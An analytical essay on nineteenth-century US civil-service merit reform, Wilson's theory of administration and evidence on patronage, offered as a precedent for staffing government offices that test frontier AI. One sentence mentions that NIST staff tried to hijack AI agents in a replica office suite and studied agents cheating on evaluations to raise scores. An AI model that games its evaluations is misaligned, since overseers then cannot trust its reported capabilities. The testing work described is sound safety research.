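# Civil-service merit reform as a precedent for staffing government offices that audit frontier AI

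## The spoils system, the 1883 reform and today's AI testing offices

Civil-service merit reform replaces party appointment to government jobs with appointment on tested ability. In the United States it began with the Pendleton Act, a federal law of January 1883, and over the next seventy years it spread from about a tenth of federal posts to most of them. Woodrow Wilson, a young scholar who later became president, gave the reform a theory in 1887 by arguing that public administration should become a trained profession. The reform is one possible model for staffing the small offices that the American and British governments have run since 2023 to test the most capable AI systems. Those offices need experts who can do the work and report what they find. How good a model the reform is depends on what it changed, and therefore on the system it was meant to end.

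### Jobs as payment

Under the spoils system, which prevailed for most of the nineteenth century, the party that won the presidency filled federal jobs with its supporters, who lost them when it lost. The democratic rationale, especially under Andrew Jackson, president from 1829, was that ordinary citizens should hold office, and only for a while, so that no permanent class of officials could form. The idea was plausible because most posts were for postmasters, postal clerks, land-office clerks, surveyors and customs employees, jobs that the economists Johnson and Libecap call "relatively simple ones" in *Replacing Political Patronage with Merit* (1994).

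Johnson and Libecap describe the spoils system as a chain of trades. The Constitution gave the president the right to fill executive posts. The president traded these posts to members of Congress for votes on bills and help with re-election, and the members let local party bosses hand them out because they needed the bosses' help to win nomination. In return for their jobs, federal workers arranged political meetings, escorted voters to the polls and attended party caucuses. They also owed the party an "assessment" of between 2 and 10 percent of their salary. Parties mailed each worker a letter with a return envelope and kept track of who had paid, and those who did not pay lost their jobs. Federal wages appear to have run above the market rate to leave room for the assessment, so taxpayers were in effect financing the party. In 1878 the Republican Congressional Committee raised $106,000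 for campaigns, $80,000 of it from federal employees.

A change of party in the presidency meant mass replacement of officeholders. Grover Cleveland took office in 1885 as the first Democratic president in a generation, and his administration dismissed, suspended or sought the resignation of 43,087 fourth-class postmasters, who ran village post offices part-time. According to The Conversation, his Republican successor, Benjamin Harrison, replaced 43,823 of 58,623 postmasters. Both purges came after the 1883 Act, which did not initially cover such posts.

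The federal government's growth undermined the spoils system. It had 4,837 civilian employees in 1816, 51,020 in 1871 and 100,020 in 1881. A patron could monitor a handful of appointees but not thousands, and handing out jobs took up the time of the people who controlled them. James Garfield, then a congressman, complained in 1870 that appointments took a third of the working hours of senators and representatives. Merchants also objected, because they depended on the mails and the customhouses. Three-quarters of all customs duties came through the port of New York, where in 1877 the Treasury's Jay Commission judged the workforce at least 20 percent too large.

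Reformers also had Britain as an example. The Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854 had recommended that the British civil service hire through open competitive examinations and promote by merit. In 1877 the Jay Commission pointed to Britain's merit-staffed customhouses as much better run than the American ones.

On 2 July 1881 Charles Guiteau shot James Garfield, who had been president since March and died in September. Guiteau believed that Garfield owed him an office, according to the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), and reformers used this to argue for their cause. The assassination is the usual explanation for the 1883 law, but it probably explains the timing better than the cause. Congressman Thomas Jenckes had already introduced a reform bill in 1865, according to Maffucci's *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service* (2026), and President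 Grant had tried merit hiring in New York in the 1870s until Congress cut off funding. Johnson and Libecap attribute the reform mainly to the difficulty of managing a large patronage workforce, and evidence from the states gives this explanation some support. By 1941, seven of the ten most populous states had statewide merit systems, while 25 of the other 38 had none.

### What the Pendleton Act contained

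President Chester Arthur signed the Act on 16 January 1883. Its text, which the National Archives' *Pendleton Act (1883)* reproduces in full, is short and deals mostly with administrative arrangements.

The 1883 reform centered on examinations. These had to be open to all applicants, competitive, and "practical in their character", meaning relevant to the duties of the job. Agencies had to choose from among the highest scorers, and in practice the examiners sent them the top three names. Examiners could not consider a recommendation from a senator or representative, except as to an applicant's character or place of residence. The early exams were not hard. In 1884, 58 percent of candidates reached the pass mark of 65 percent, according to *The Continuing Political Conflict over Control of Federal Employees* (Johnson and Libecap, 1994). The exams screened for basic competence and ranked the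 candidates who passed.

A little-noticed clause of the 1883 Act allowed the examiners to fill a vacancy through a non-competitive examination when competent people did not compete for it. So Congress had foreseen that an open contest would not draw the right candidates for some posts, and it treated those posts as exceptions.

A three-member Civil Service Commission ran the system. The president nominated its members, no more than two of them from the same party, and the Senate confirmed them. The president could also remove them, so the commission was bipartisan but not fully independent. Local boards of serving officials held the examinations, and an examiner who corruptly falsified a mark risked a fine of up to $1,000 or a year in prison. Recruits served probation before their appointment became permanent, so the agency could see their actual work after the written test.

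The Act also barred federal officials from soliciting political contributions from other federal employees, banned anyone from collecting them in a government building, and prohibited officials from dismissing, promoting or demoting an employee for giving or refusing to give. Violators faced a fine of up to $5,000, up to three years in prison, or both. Employees could still work in campaigns voluntarily until a 1907 rule barred those in merit posts from doing so.

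Finally, the Act left its own reach open. It started with clerks in the Washington departments and with customs districts and post offices that had at least fifty employees, and it empowered the president to bring in further classes of job by order. The posts under merit rules made up the "classified service". Johnson and Libecap trace its share of federal civilian jobs:

| Year | Share under merit rules |
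|---|---|
| 1884 | slightly over 10% |
| 1897 | about 45% |
| 1921 | 80% |
| 1936 | 60% |

The share dipped in the 1930s because Congress exempted most of the agencies created under the New Deal. Maffucci puts it at roughly 90 percent by the 1950s.

Presidents drove most of the early growth of the classified service, with executive orders accounting for nearly 65 percent of it up to 1903. An outgoing president could use this power for partisan ends by classifying posts his supporters already held, and from 1888 those supporters did not have to sit the examination. Johnson and Libecap calculate that additions in the months between an election and the handover made up about a fifth of all growth up to 1913, so the practice was real but contributed only a minor share, despite the emphasis historians have placed on it. Presidents could also remove posts from the classified service, as William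 McKinley did with 9,185 of them.

### When protection against dismissal arrived

The Act mainly regulated hiring and did little to limit dismissal. Accounts of the reform often blur this. The introduction on the National Archives page says the Act made it unlawful to fire covered employees for political reasons, and The Conversation makes a similar statement, but the text barred dismissal only for giving or withholding political contributions or for refusing to do political work. A Senate report of 1882 stated that the bill left tenure and dismissal "where it finds them", apart from protecting employees who refused to pay assessments or do partisan work. Even a capable clerk had no claim to the job, and a department head could still dismiss him without giving a reason. The examination made this less tempting because the replacement had to pass it too.

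General protection came later and in stages, according to *What is Due Process in Federal Civil Service Employment?* (2015) by the Merit Systems Protection Board, the federal body that now hears dismissal appeals. In 1896 Cleveland forbade removals for political or religious opinions. On 27 July 1897 McKinley allowed removal from posts subject to competitive examination only for "just cause and upon written charges", with notice to the employee and a chance to reply.

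McKinley's rule was an executive order, however, so its enforcement rested with the president, and a later president could loosen it. Theodore Roosevelt did so in *Executive Order* (1905), directing that employees be removed without a hearing whenever the president or a department head was satisfied that they were inefficient, as long as the cause was stated in writing and filed. Roosevelt and his successor, William Howard Taft, also forbade employees to lobby Congress except through their department heads, under threat of dismissal.

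Congress responded with the Lloyd–La Follette Act of 24 August 1912. The act allowed removal from the classified service only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of said service", and it required written reasons and time to answer them. One abuse that Senator Robert La Follette had put on the record involved an efficient employee who won a promotion and, a few weeks later, lost the job for telling the press about working conditions that had already killed four people.

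Even the 1912 law gave no right to a hearing, and no outside body judged whether the stated cause was good. Veterans got a right of appeal in 1944, though agencies often disregarded the results until Congress made them binding in 1948. President Kennedy extended the same right to the rest of the competitive service in 1962, and Congress wrote a general system of appeals into law in 1978. General protection against removal is therefore best dated to 1897, by presidential order, and 1912, by statute. The delay matters to anyone who wants to borrow from the reform, because from 1883 to 1897 the merit system tested applicants but gave employees almost no protection against removal.

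### The offices that test frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and governments that want to know what they can do have to test them.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. Slides from NIST (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe several kinds of evaluation done by its AI center. The center runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It works with other agencies to check whether models have skills that would help in cyberattacks or in chemical and biological weapons work. It also tests the security of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its staff built a replica of the Google Workspace office suite from scratch, filled it with thousands of realistic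 files, and tried to hijack agents working inside it. They have also published research on how agents cheat on evaluations to get higher scores. An evaluator therefore has to write the test, run it, and work out whether the score is valid, which is far more specialized work than sorting mail.

An audit is broader than an evaluation. It independently checks a developer's models, practices and claims against a standard, using evaluations as one of its tools. Cars offer a rough comparison, which the Associated Press drew in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Federal researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and set national safety standards. The crash corresponds to an evaluation, while an audit would also check whether the manufacturer meets the standard and whether its account of its own testing is true.

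The Biden administration set up the American testing office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists the duties Lutnick assigned. The center is the industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing. It evaluates American and foreign systems, particularly for national security risks, and coordinates this work across agencies. It also negotiates voluntary agreements with AI companies and helps write guidelines and standards. Because the agreements are voluntary, the center is currently much more an evaluator than an auditor.

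The office got its third name in the autumn of 2026. In late September President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In early November it had no permanent director.

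Its British counterpart, UK AISI, was also founded as the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after their release, informs British and allied policymakers about the risks, and researches remedies. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and describes its design as "like a startup in the government". Its research leaders include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

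Those careers point to a difficulty with the precedent, which is that the 1883 reform kept unqualified people out of jobs that many could do, while AI testing offices need to recruit people with rare skills. In 1886 Senator Zebulon Vance of North Carolina tried to repeal the Pendleton Act, arguing that for any vacant office there were "one million American citizens competent to fill it". He lost, 33 votes to 6, but his claim, though exaggerated, was broadly right for most federal jobs of the time. Competent clerks were plentiful, and the trouble was that party managers decided who got in. Top AI researchers are harder to find. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called on federal agencies to prioritize recruiting them, and in March 2026 NIST was still asking its outside advisers how to speed that recruitment up. It is an open question how much of the system built by the earlier reformers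 would help with this task.

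## What Wilson argued in 1887

The Pendleton Act changed how people got federal jobs but left the work itself much as it was. Wilson's *The Study of Administration* dealt with that work. The essay ran to 26 pages in the June 1887 issue of the *Political Science Quarterly*. Wilson was then a thirty-year-old academic who knew government mainly from books. *Woodrow Wilson and the Study of Administration* (Stillman, 1973) recounts that in 1885 he told his future wife he could write about administration without visiting Washington, since he had just written a book about Congress that way. Most of the works on his reading list were German. He assembled the text from three earlier drafts and first delivered it as a lecture at Cornell University, which helps explain its many metaphors and why scholars still disagree about what it means.

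### The argument, step by step

1. Governing has become harder. For most of history, Wilson wrote, political thinkers asked who should make the law and left the carrying out of it to clerks as "practical detail". That was reasonable while government did little. By the 1880s it was "getting to be harder to run a constitution than to frame one", and his main example was big business. European governments were buying or building telegraph and railroad lines. Even if the United States did not follow them, he thought, it "must make itself master of masterful corporations". Congress had just set up a federal commission to regulate the railroads, and Wilson expected such work to take a good deal of knowledge and experience.

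2. Better appointments are only the beginning. Wilson called civil-service reform "but a prelude to a fuller administrative reform". Merit hiring took party out of the offices and so made it possible to run them in a businesslike way. Someone still had to work out how to organize them, which methods they should use, and how to get the most done for the least money and effort.

3. Administration lies outside politics. Politics "sets the tasks for administration", Wilson wrote, but must not "manipulate its offices". He took this politics–administration distinction from Johann Kaspar Bluntschli, a Heidelberg professor who had taught two of his own teachers. Bluntschli assigned the large and general activities of the state to politics and the small and particular ones to administration. Passing a tax law is therefore politics. Assessing and collecting the tax is administration, and so are delivering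 the mail, recruiting soldiers and hanging a criminal.

4. Officials need wide discretion, and the public must be able to see who is responsible. Wilson worried more about scattered power than about concentrated power. If many people share a decision, nobody can tell whom to blame for it. If the head of an office makes it, the public can watch that person and call him to account. "There is no danger in power, if only it be not irresponsible." Public opinion should act as an "authoritative critic" of broad policy and keep out of daily detail, much as a householder leaves the cook to manage the fires and ovens.

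5. Officials need special schooling. The new college courses in political science would produce critics of government, and perhaps legislators, but few people able to run an office. Wilson wanted candidates to arrive at the civil-service examinations already prepared for "liberal tests as to technical knowledge", and he wanted further drill after appointment. This asked far more than the early examinations did.

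6. Americans can borrow methods from Prussia and France without borrowing their politics. Those countries had the best administration, in Wilson's view, because rulers such as Frederick the Great and Napoleon could impose a simple plan, while a democracy has to persuade millions of people who disagree. But a method does not carry its owner's purpose with it. If he saw "a murderous fellow sharpening a knife cleverly", he could copy the sharpening and leave out the murder.

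Wilson pointed out that his case for borrowing foreign administrative methods depends on his distinction between politics and administration. Copying a Prussian office is safe only if its methods can be separated from the monarchy they served. Anyone who doubts the distinction therefore has reason to doubt the borrowing too, including the use of nineteenth-century methods in a twenty-first-century office.

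### Two common misreadings

The Pendleton Act was already more than four years old when Wilson's essay appeared, so the essay could not have led to it. Wilson wrote of civil-service reform as a movement already under way, and he credited the reformers with the idea that administration lies outside politics, a point he thought "too obvious to need further discussion". When he spoke at Cornell, he included a stronger passage that he later cut. Stillman takes it to be a defense of the new civil service system, then three years old. The law seems to have helped prompt the essay. Raadschelders (2002), in *Woodrow Wilson on the History of Government*, judges Wilson's line of thought not particularly unusual for its time.

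Wilson wanted officials to follow the policy of elected leaders, though "outside politics" can also be misread as "beyond the control of elected leaders". He conceded that many thoughtful people feared a trained corps of officials would become "an offensive official class". His answer was that officials would serve "during good behavior", which he defined as "steady, hearty allegiance to the policy of the government they serve". Statesmen who answered directly to public opinion would make that policy, not permanent officials. Officials would be protected from party managers who wanted their jobs for supporters, but would have no license to pursue policies of their own. He contrasted this with Germany, where, as he saw it, the official served "an irresponsible minister" instead of the public.

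Wilson put more weight on protecting officials than on controlling them. Overeem (2021), in *Public administration and politics*, explains this by comparing him with the German sociologist Max Weber, who also wanted to keep politics and administration apart. Weber wrote in a country with a powerful and respected bureaucracy, and he feared that officials would dominate the politicians. In the United States officials had little standing, so Wilson feared that politicians would dominate them. An AI testing office with a small staff and few legal powers is closer to Wilson's case than to Weber's.

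Wilson defined good behavior as allegiance to the government's policy, but he did not discuss the risk that the policy itself could be bad. Under his own presidency, that policy came to include racial segregation in federal offices. The political scientist Norton Long made the general point in 1952. He was glad that American officials were not a neutral instrument like the German bureaucracy, whose members had served the Nazis and later pleaded that they were following orders. Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, replies that the Nazi state violated the distinction between politics and administration more than it applied it. That may be so, but it leaves open what an official should do when a lawful government adopts a bad policy.

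Wilson also did not address offices whose main product is information. A postmaster can do the job by following policy, but an evaluator who finds that a model is dangerous also has a duty to report that finding accurately, even when the government would prefer to hear that the model is safe. Frank Goodnow, a scholar of administrative law, came closer to addressing such work in *Politics and Administration* (1900). As Overeem summarizes the book, Goodnow divided the administration of government into purely executive work, managerial work, and semi-judicial work done by inspectors, election officers and statisticians. He wanted direct political supervision of the purely executive work only. Someone who tests AI models has more in common with an inspector or a statistician than with a postmaster, so Goodnow offers better support than Wilson for shielding test results from political pressure.

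### Objections and replies

Wilson admitted that nobody could trace a line between administrative and other functions through the departments of a real government without running "up hill and down dale" through so many exceptions that most people would lose sight of it. Stillman argues that the essay raised more issues than it resolved, because Wilson never clearly defined the substance and boundaries of his field. Wilson made a similar criticism in a letter to a reader, calling the essay "too broad, too general, too vague".

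Overeem defends Wilson on the ground that he was separating two functions, and that one department or official may perform both. He also offers a plausible explanation for Wilson's wavering, which is that Wilson wanted to keep the spoils system out of administration while letting democratic control in, but used the word "politics" for both. Read this way, the distinction is coherent, but whoever sets up an office still has to go through its decisions and settle which belong to elected leaders and which to the staff.

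Political scientists of the 1930s and 1940s made the more damaging criticism that officials inevitably make policy. Luther Gulick wrote in 1933 that circumstances compel any government employee with discretion to do so. Herbert Simon stressed in *Administrative Behavior* that administrators make decisions as well as carry them out. Dwight Waldo, whose *The Administrative State* (1948) became the classic attack, rejected any sharp division between deciding and executing. Legislators writing a tax law cannot foresee every case, for instance, and an assessor who settles the unforeseen ones is in effect adding to the law.

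According to Overeem, these critics were attacking a position that Wilson had not taken. From Gulick onward, they replaced Wilson's "politics" with "policy", which turned a rule against party interference into a rule that officials must never shape policy. This is a convincing reading of the essay. Wilson wrote that the administrator "is not and ought not to be a mere passive instrument", and the fourth step of his argument depends on officials making decisions. Waldo too said that he objected mostly to "the spirit of rigid separatism".

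Overeem then reverses the argument from discretion, arguing that discretion presupposes political control. He draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because something surrounds it. Officials have discretion only within limits that a higher authority has set. This is a good answer only where legislators have set real limits. Overeem also argues that facts about what officials do cannot refute a claim about what they ought to do. This is logically sound but settles little because, as he accepts, a norm that nobody could follow would be useless.

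Sager and Rosser are less forgiving in *The politics of the politics-administration dichotomy*. They separate three claims: that politics and administration should be apart, that they are in fact apart, and that scholars can usefully treat them as apart to study how they interact. They accept only the third. Some evidence suggests that they reject the first too quickly, since a norm can be useful even if people follow it imperfectly. Maynard-Moody and Kelly, whose 1993 research Overeem discusses, analyzed 54 stories that public managers told about their dealings with elected officials. They concluded that the distinction describes the managers' work inaccurately but still guides how managers and politicians treat each other.

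Simon proposed replacing the split between deciding and executing with one between questions of fact and questions of value. For an AI testing office, this works better than Bluntschli's division into large and small matters. How often a model succeeds at a cyberattack exercise is a question of fact, however large its consequences, while what success rate is too high is a question of value. The two kinds of question cannot be fully separated, because choosing the exercise requires judging which attacks matter.

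Some critics object to the distinction on constitutional grounds. Pestritto (2006), in *The Progressive Origins of the Administrative State*, sees it as the idea behind a system that delegates lawmaking to officials, combines several powers in one agency and weakens the president's control, undercutting the separation of powers on which the American Constitution rests. The objection is serious for agencies that write binding rules and then judge who has broken them. It is much weaker for an office that tests models under voluntary agreements and reports the results, though it would be stronger if Congress gave such an office the power to block a release.

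Wilson's own views also shifted. In lecture notes from the early 1890s he described administration as "indirectly a constant source of public law", which comes close to what Gulick and Simon said decades later, and he stopped recommending business as the model for government. Cook (1997), in *Administration as a civic institution in the political thought of Woodrow Wilson*, traces in these lectures a growing belief that administration helps to form a democracy as well as to serve it. Wilson did not drop the distinction between policy and administration, and in the 1890s he was still telling students to separate offices of policy from "offices of administration proper". As president, he had second thoughts about the expansion of administrative power he had once urged, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Woodrow Wilson's Retreat*.

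The historian Paul Van Riper raised a different objection, that hardly anyone read the essay for decades. Raadschelders, relying on Van Riper, reports that nobody quoted it until the 1930s and that it gained its high standing only after 1945. Overeem puts the first scholarly reference slightly earlier, in a 1926 textbook by Leonard White. Either way, the gap between publication and first citation is about forty years. White later wrote that the essay "introduced this country to the idea of administration", which is hard to reconcile with so few readers.

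Overeem replies, correctly, that an argument can be good even if people ignored it. But presidents and Congress extended the merit system to most federal jobs without consulting Wilson's essay, so nobody can present the results of that system as the results of his plan. Evidence that the methods work has to come from outside the essay, which offers only reasons.

### The argument applied to AI oversight

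Wilson also wrote that we can safely borrow the science of administration from another time or place only if we "read all fundamental differences of condition into its essential tenets". With that condition in mind, the strongest argument for applying his essay to the staffing of AI testing offices has five premises.

1. *Fact.* Governments have taken on the task of finding out what frontier AI models can do, and the companies that build these models know far more about them than most officials do. They are the "masterful corporations" of the present. This premise is secure.

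2. *Fact.* A government needs people answerable to it who can run evaluations and judge the results, because otherwise it has to take the companies' word. This is also hard to dispute, although it leaves open how many of those people must be permanent employees.

3. *Fact.* Offices work better when they choose staff by tested ability and protect them from party dismissal than when they hand out jobs as rewards. Wilson asserted this and measured nothing. He relied on the reputation of Prussian and French administration, so the premise stands or falls with later research.

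4. *Analogy.* The work of an AI testing office divides in roughly the way Wilson thought tax collection did. Elected leaders decide which dangers matter and how much risk to accept, and trained staff decide how to test for them and report what they find. The likeness is only partial. A tax assessor applies a detailed law, while the American testing office works mostly from duties that a cabinet secretary assigned to it, and its staff may have to settle questions of value that nobody above them has answered.

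5. *Analogy.* The methods that suited clerks and customs officers also suit scarce specialists whom companies are competing to hire. This is the weakest premise, since an examination can only rank the people who turn up. Wilson's railroad example does little to help. A review of all appointments to federal regulatory commissions from 1887 to 1935, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found few experts among the commissioners and a large number of former politicians. The bodies that were supposed to master the corporations of his day were therefore not, at the top, the technically schooled service he had called for.

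A government that wants to oversee frontier AI well should staff its testing offices with specially trained people chosen for tested ability. It should give them wide discretion under heads whom the public can identify and who answer to elected leaders, and it should stop political parties from using the jobs as rewards.

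## What merit reform did to government performance

Wilson gave no measurements of what merit hiring achieved, and other claims from the period have little evidence to support them. In 1897 the Civil Service Commission reported that merit hiring had cut the cost of collecting customs duties by about a quarter, but it didn't make clear where the figure came from. Nobody reliably measured the Pendleton Act's effects until around 2020, when two pairs of economists digitized the government's old staff registers and annual reports. One pair studied post offices and found a clear improvement, while the other studied customs districts and found better-qualified staff but no better results.

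### Post offices

In *Strengthening State Capacity*, Aneja and Xu (2024) studied the Post Office, the largest civilian agency. Its branches all did the same job, but the reform reached them at different times. The 1883 Act first covered 23 big-city offices with at least fifty employees, and about thirty more were added as they grew to that size. In 1893, President Harrison extended the reform by order to the 556 remaining offices that delivered mail to people's doors.

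Aneja and Xu's 2023 draft of *Strengthening State Capacity* covers 2,319 cities between 1879 and 1901. Its main measure of performance is the number of errors a post office made in sending mail on to other cities. Clerks of the Railway Mail Service, a separate branch that carried mail over long distances, recorded these errors, so no post office counted its own. The count leaves out mail that went astray within a city.

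The method is called difference-in-differences. Aneja and Xu take the change in errors in cities that came under the Act and subtract the change over the same years in cities that did not, so that anything affecting every post office alike cancels out. In simplified form, they estimate

log(errors) = β × (reformed × after) + city effect + year effect

where β is the effect of the reform, the city effect absorbs lasting differences between places, and the year effect, which can vary by state, absorbs shared trends. In Aneja and Xu's *Online Appendix for "Strengthening State Capacity"*, β is −0.194, or about 18 percent fewer errors. Mail handled per carrier rose by about 15 percent, and the cost of handling each item fell by about 12 percent, although the cost estimate narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

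Unreformed offices had four or five workers on average, and the offices reformed in 1883 had about 200 more. Big cities may have been improving anyway, so Aneja and Xu controlled for the size of each office and, in a further test, for other traits picked from a list of 31, such as literacy and the presence of a telegraph office. Errors in the two groups of cities moved in parallel before the reform and diverged only afterwards. The result also held when they dropped any one state from the 1893 wave, all cities with a customs house, or all cities that were reforming their own municipal services. They found no sign that telegraphs, railways or postal inspectors had expanded more in the reformed cities.

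These checks make the fall in errors credible, but its size is less certain. Aneja and Xu's 2022 draft of *Strengthening State Capacity* put it at 11 percent and the 2023 draft at 15 to 20 percent. Most of the precision comes from the mid-sized offices reformed in 1893. In the 2023 draft, the estimate for the 23 very large offices reformed in 1883 is similar but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The productivity figures come entirely from the 1883 reforms, because the data on mail volumes stop in 1891.

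Aneja and Xu's data suggest that the gains did not come from better recruits, although the pair initially suspected that they did, according to the American Economic Association. Five years after the reform reached an office, patronage appointees still made up half its staff on average, and the new recruits closely resembled the old ones in age, literacy, sex, race and place of birth. These measures are crude, since the census of the time did not record schooling, and they could have missed a difference in ability.

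The reform did keep postal workers in their jobs longer. In the 2023 draft, about 18 percent left in an average year, and the reform cut that rate by a little over a quarter. Almost all of the reduction came in presidential election years. Average experience, only 1.4 years across the sample, rose by more than seven months. Employees who had got their jobs through a party also stayed longer once their office came under the Act, so the selection of more loyal or steadier people through examinations cannot explain the improvement.

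Performance also improved mainly in election years. In the 2023 draft, the error rate fell sharply in election years and hardly at all in other years. The published estimate is smaller and just short of statistical significance, so the evidence for an election-year pattern in errors is weaker than the evidence for the overall decline. The evidence for this pattern is stronger for mail handled per carrier. The pattern is probably because post offices that no longer replaced their clerks after each election kept people who knew the work.

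The reform may have weakened local parties too. The 2023 draft reports that the number of openly partisan newspapers, which parties often financed, fell by about 9 percent in reformed cities. Aneja and Xu call this evidence suggestive, and they have only one election before the reform to compare with.

### Customs districts

*Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2024) applied the same method to the Customs Service, which collected more than half of federal revenue in the early 1880s. The Act required exams in the 11 districts with at least fifty employees, but only for posts paying $900 a year or more. Moreira and Pérez compared these districts with smaller ones that had at least ten employees, before and after 1883.

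The examinations changed who was hired into the customs service. Moreira and Pérez's 2021 working paper, *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, matches customs employees to earlier censuses to identify their previous occupations. New hires in posts that required an examination were 9 percentage points more likely to have had a professional occupation, such as law or accounting. Before the reform, fewer than 10 percent of new hires had one. They were also 11 points less likely to have come from unskilled work or to have had no occupation. Among all employees, including those who had joined before 1883, the change was small.

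The reform also cut the share of employees who left within two years by 12.6 percentage points, a 27 percent reduction from the 47 percent who left in the comparison districts. The effect appeared in the years after the presidency had changed parties and was close to zero otherwise.

Turnover fell even though employees would not gain general protection against dismissal for years. Moreira and Pérez suggest that politicians gained little by dismissing an employee if they could not give the job to a supporter. The Civil Service Commission had made the same point, writing that the rule removed "most of the temptations to make unjustifiable removals". The explanation also fits the post offices, so the examination seems to have served partly as job security.

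None of this raised revenue collected per dollar spent, either in the first ten years or over twenty. That ratio was the main measure of performance, and the reformers themselves had used it to attack patronage. Revenue and spending, taken separately, did not change detectably either. The estimates leave room for modest effects, but Moreira and Pérez can rule out a cut in expenses of more than 17 percent and a rise in revenue of more than 21 percent. The limit on expenses is enough to reject the Commission's claim that a quarter was saved.

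Officials meanwhile created more of the jobs that the Act did not cover. Before 1883, jobs of these kinds made up less than 15 percent of the total in the covered districts. The reform raised an employee's chance of holding one by 18 percentage points, and a new hire's chance by 26. The increase came entirely from posts paying less than $900. The number of exempt employees rose by about 62 percent, while the number in examined posts, such as clerks and inspectors, fell by about 20 percent, although that fall could be due to chance. At Burlington, Vermont, a collector appointed under President Cleveland started with 21 posts subject to examination and had three left by March 1888. Officials could take a post out of the system simply by lowering its salary or changing its title.

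The reform did not reduce the fixed sum that Congress gave the Customs Service, so a district that hired fewer patronage clerks could easily use the money to hire more patronage laborers, who were cheaper. Across the government, the number of patronage posts rose from 118,000 in 1883 to 150,000 in 1901, according to Government Executive (2022). Their share of all government posts fell over the same period, so the growth of government, rather than evasion, explains much of the increase.

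The collectors who ran the districts also remained political appointees. To find out whether the choice of collector mattered, Moreira and Pérez looked at 33 collectors who died in office between 1874 and 1903, since a death changes the manager for reasons unrelated to performance. Spending shifted much more around these deaths than in ordinary times. The shift in revenue per dollar was weaker, and one that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Collectors probably did affect results, but this does not establish that collectors chosen on merit would have produced better results.

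### Why the results differ

| | Post offices | Customs districts |
|---|---|---|
| Offices reformed | 23 in 1883, about 30 by 1892, 556 in 1893 | 11 in 1883 |
| Posts covered | All clerks and carriers | Most posts paying $900 or more |
| New recruits | No clear change | More from professional jobs |
| Staff departures | Down by about a quarter | Down by about a quarter |
| Performance | About 18% fewer errors | No detectable change in revenue per dollar |

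Some of the difference between the two studies may be noise. With only 11 reformed districts, Moreira and Pérez could easily have missed a moderate gain. Aneja and Xu estimate that the cost of handling a piece of mail fell by about 12 percent, and they note in their 2023 draft that the customs data do not rule out a gain of that size. Moreira and Pérez's failure to find an improvement therefore does not show that there was none.

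The type of work is a poor explanation on its own, because better staff should have improved customs work more than mail delivery. Customs officers had to establish the quantity, value and category of each shipment. Some goods were hard to classify. Pickle forks, for example, could plausibly fall under three rates of duty. Raw sugar needed a chemical test. Appraisers had to know current prices abroad, and some patronage employees could not read the languages in which merchants wrote their invoices. Before the reform, customs districts whose share of professionally experienced staff rose also tended to collect more revenue.

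A more likely explanation is that the two studies measure output differently. One counts misrouted letters, which are mistakes by the office that sent them and were recorded by people outside it. The other compares customs revenue with spending. Revenue depends on imports and the tariff Congress sets, as well as on how well officers do their jobs. An officer who applied the tariff more accurately would sometimes collect less, and one who cleared goods faster would not necessarily collect more. Spending had little room to fall while the appropriation stayed fixed. Moreira and Pérez acknowledge that their measure could miss improvements in speed and accuracy.

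Coverage probably mattered too. In a reformed post office, the Act covered every clerk and carrier, so a party could not move its supporters into a lower-paid, exempt grade. In customs, posts paying less than $900 were exempt, and officials made use of the exemption. Moreira and Pérez estimate a larger fall in turnover and a larger rise in professional backgrounds when they compare people in the same kind of post, but the differences are not statistically clear. They regard the reform's incomplete coverage as the main reason it only partly succeeded. They show convincingly that the exempt posts diluted the gains in staff quality, but they only infer that this dilution kept revenue down.

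Political managers are a weaker explanation for the difference between customhouses and post offices. Postmasters in the large cities were also political appointees, and remained so after the reform of clerks and carriers. If a political chief were enough to cancel the benefits of reform, post offices should not have improved. Collectors may have done more harm because they had more exempt jobs to give away, but that harm would have come as much from the gap in coverage as from the collector.

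Measurement and coverage are therefore the most likely reasons. Nobody can separate them with these data, because the agency with the better measure also had the fuller coverage.

### Later evidence on patronage and turnover

Studies of modern governments support the view that political turnover harms public services. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), compared Brazilian municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost office with those where it narrowly held on. Chance largely decides such close races, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, including in how well their teachers taught before the election. A change of party led to more staff replacement in schools run by the municipality, and pupils' test scores there were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, a small loss for any one child. Local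 schools outside the municipality's control showed no such effect.

Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, in *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (2020), also used close Brazilian elections, along with records of public employees from 1997 to 2014. They found that political connections to the winning side greatly improved a person's chances of getting a public job, and that the people hired this way were less competent. So patronage can do damage through selection as well as turnover, even though Aneja and Xu could detect only the effect of turnover in the post offices.

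Studies of skilled work also found better performance under merit systems. Moreira and Pérez cite Estrada's study of Mexican schools, where teachers hired by competitive examination raised pupils' test scores more than teachers chosen at the unions' discretion. They also cite Ornaghi's study of American police departments, which found less crime in cities with merit systems but no change in officers' qualifications or turnover. But Ornaghi had to identify officers from the census and could have missed such changes.

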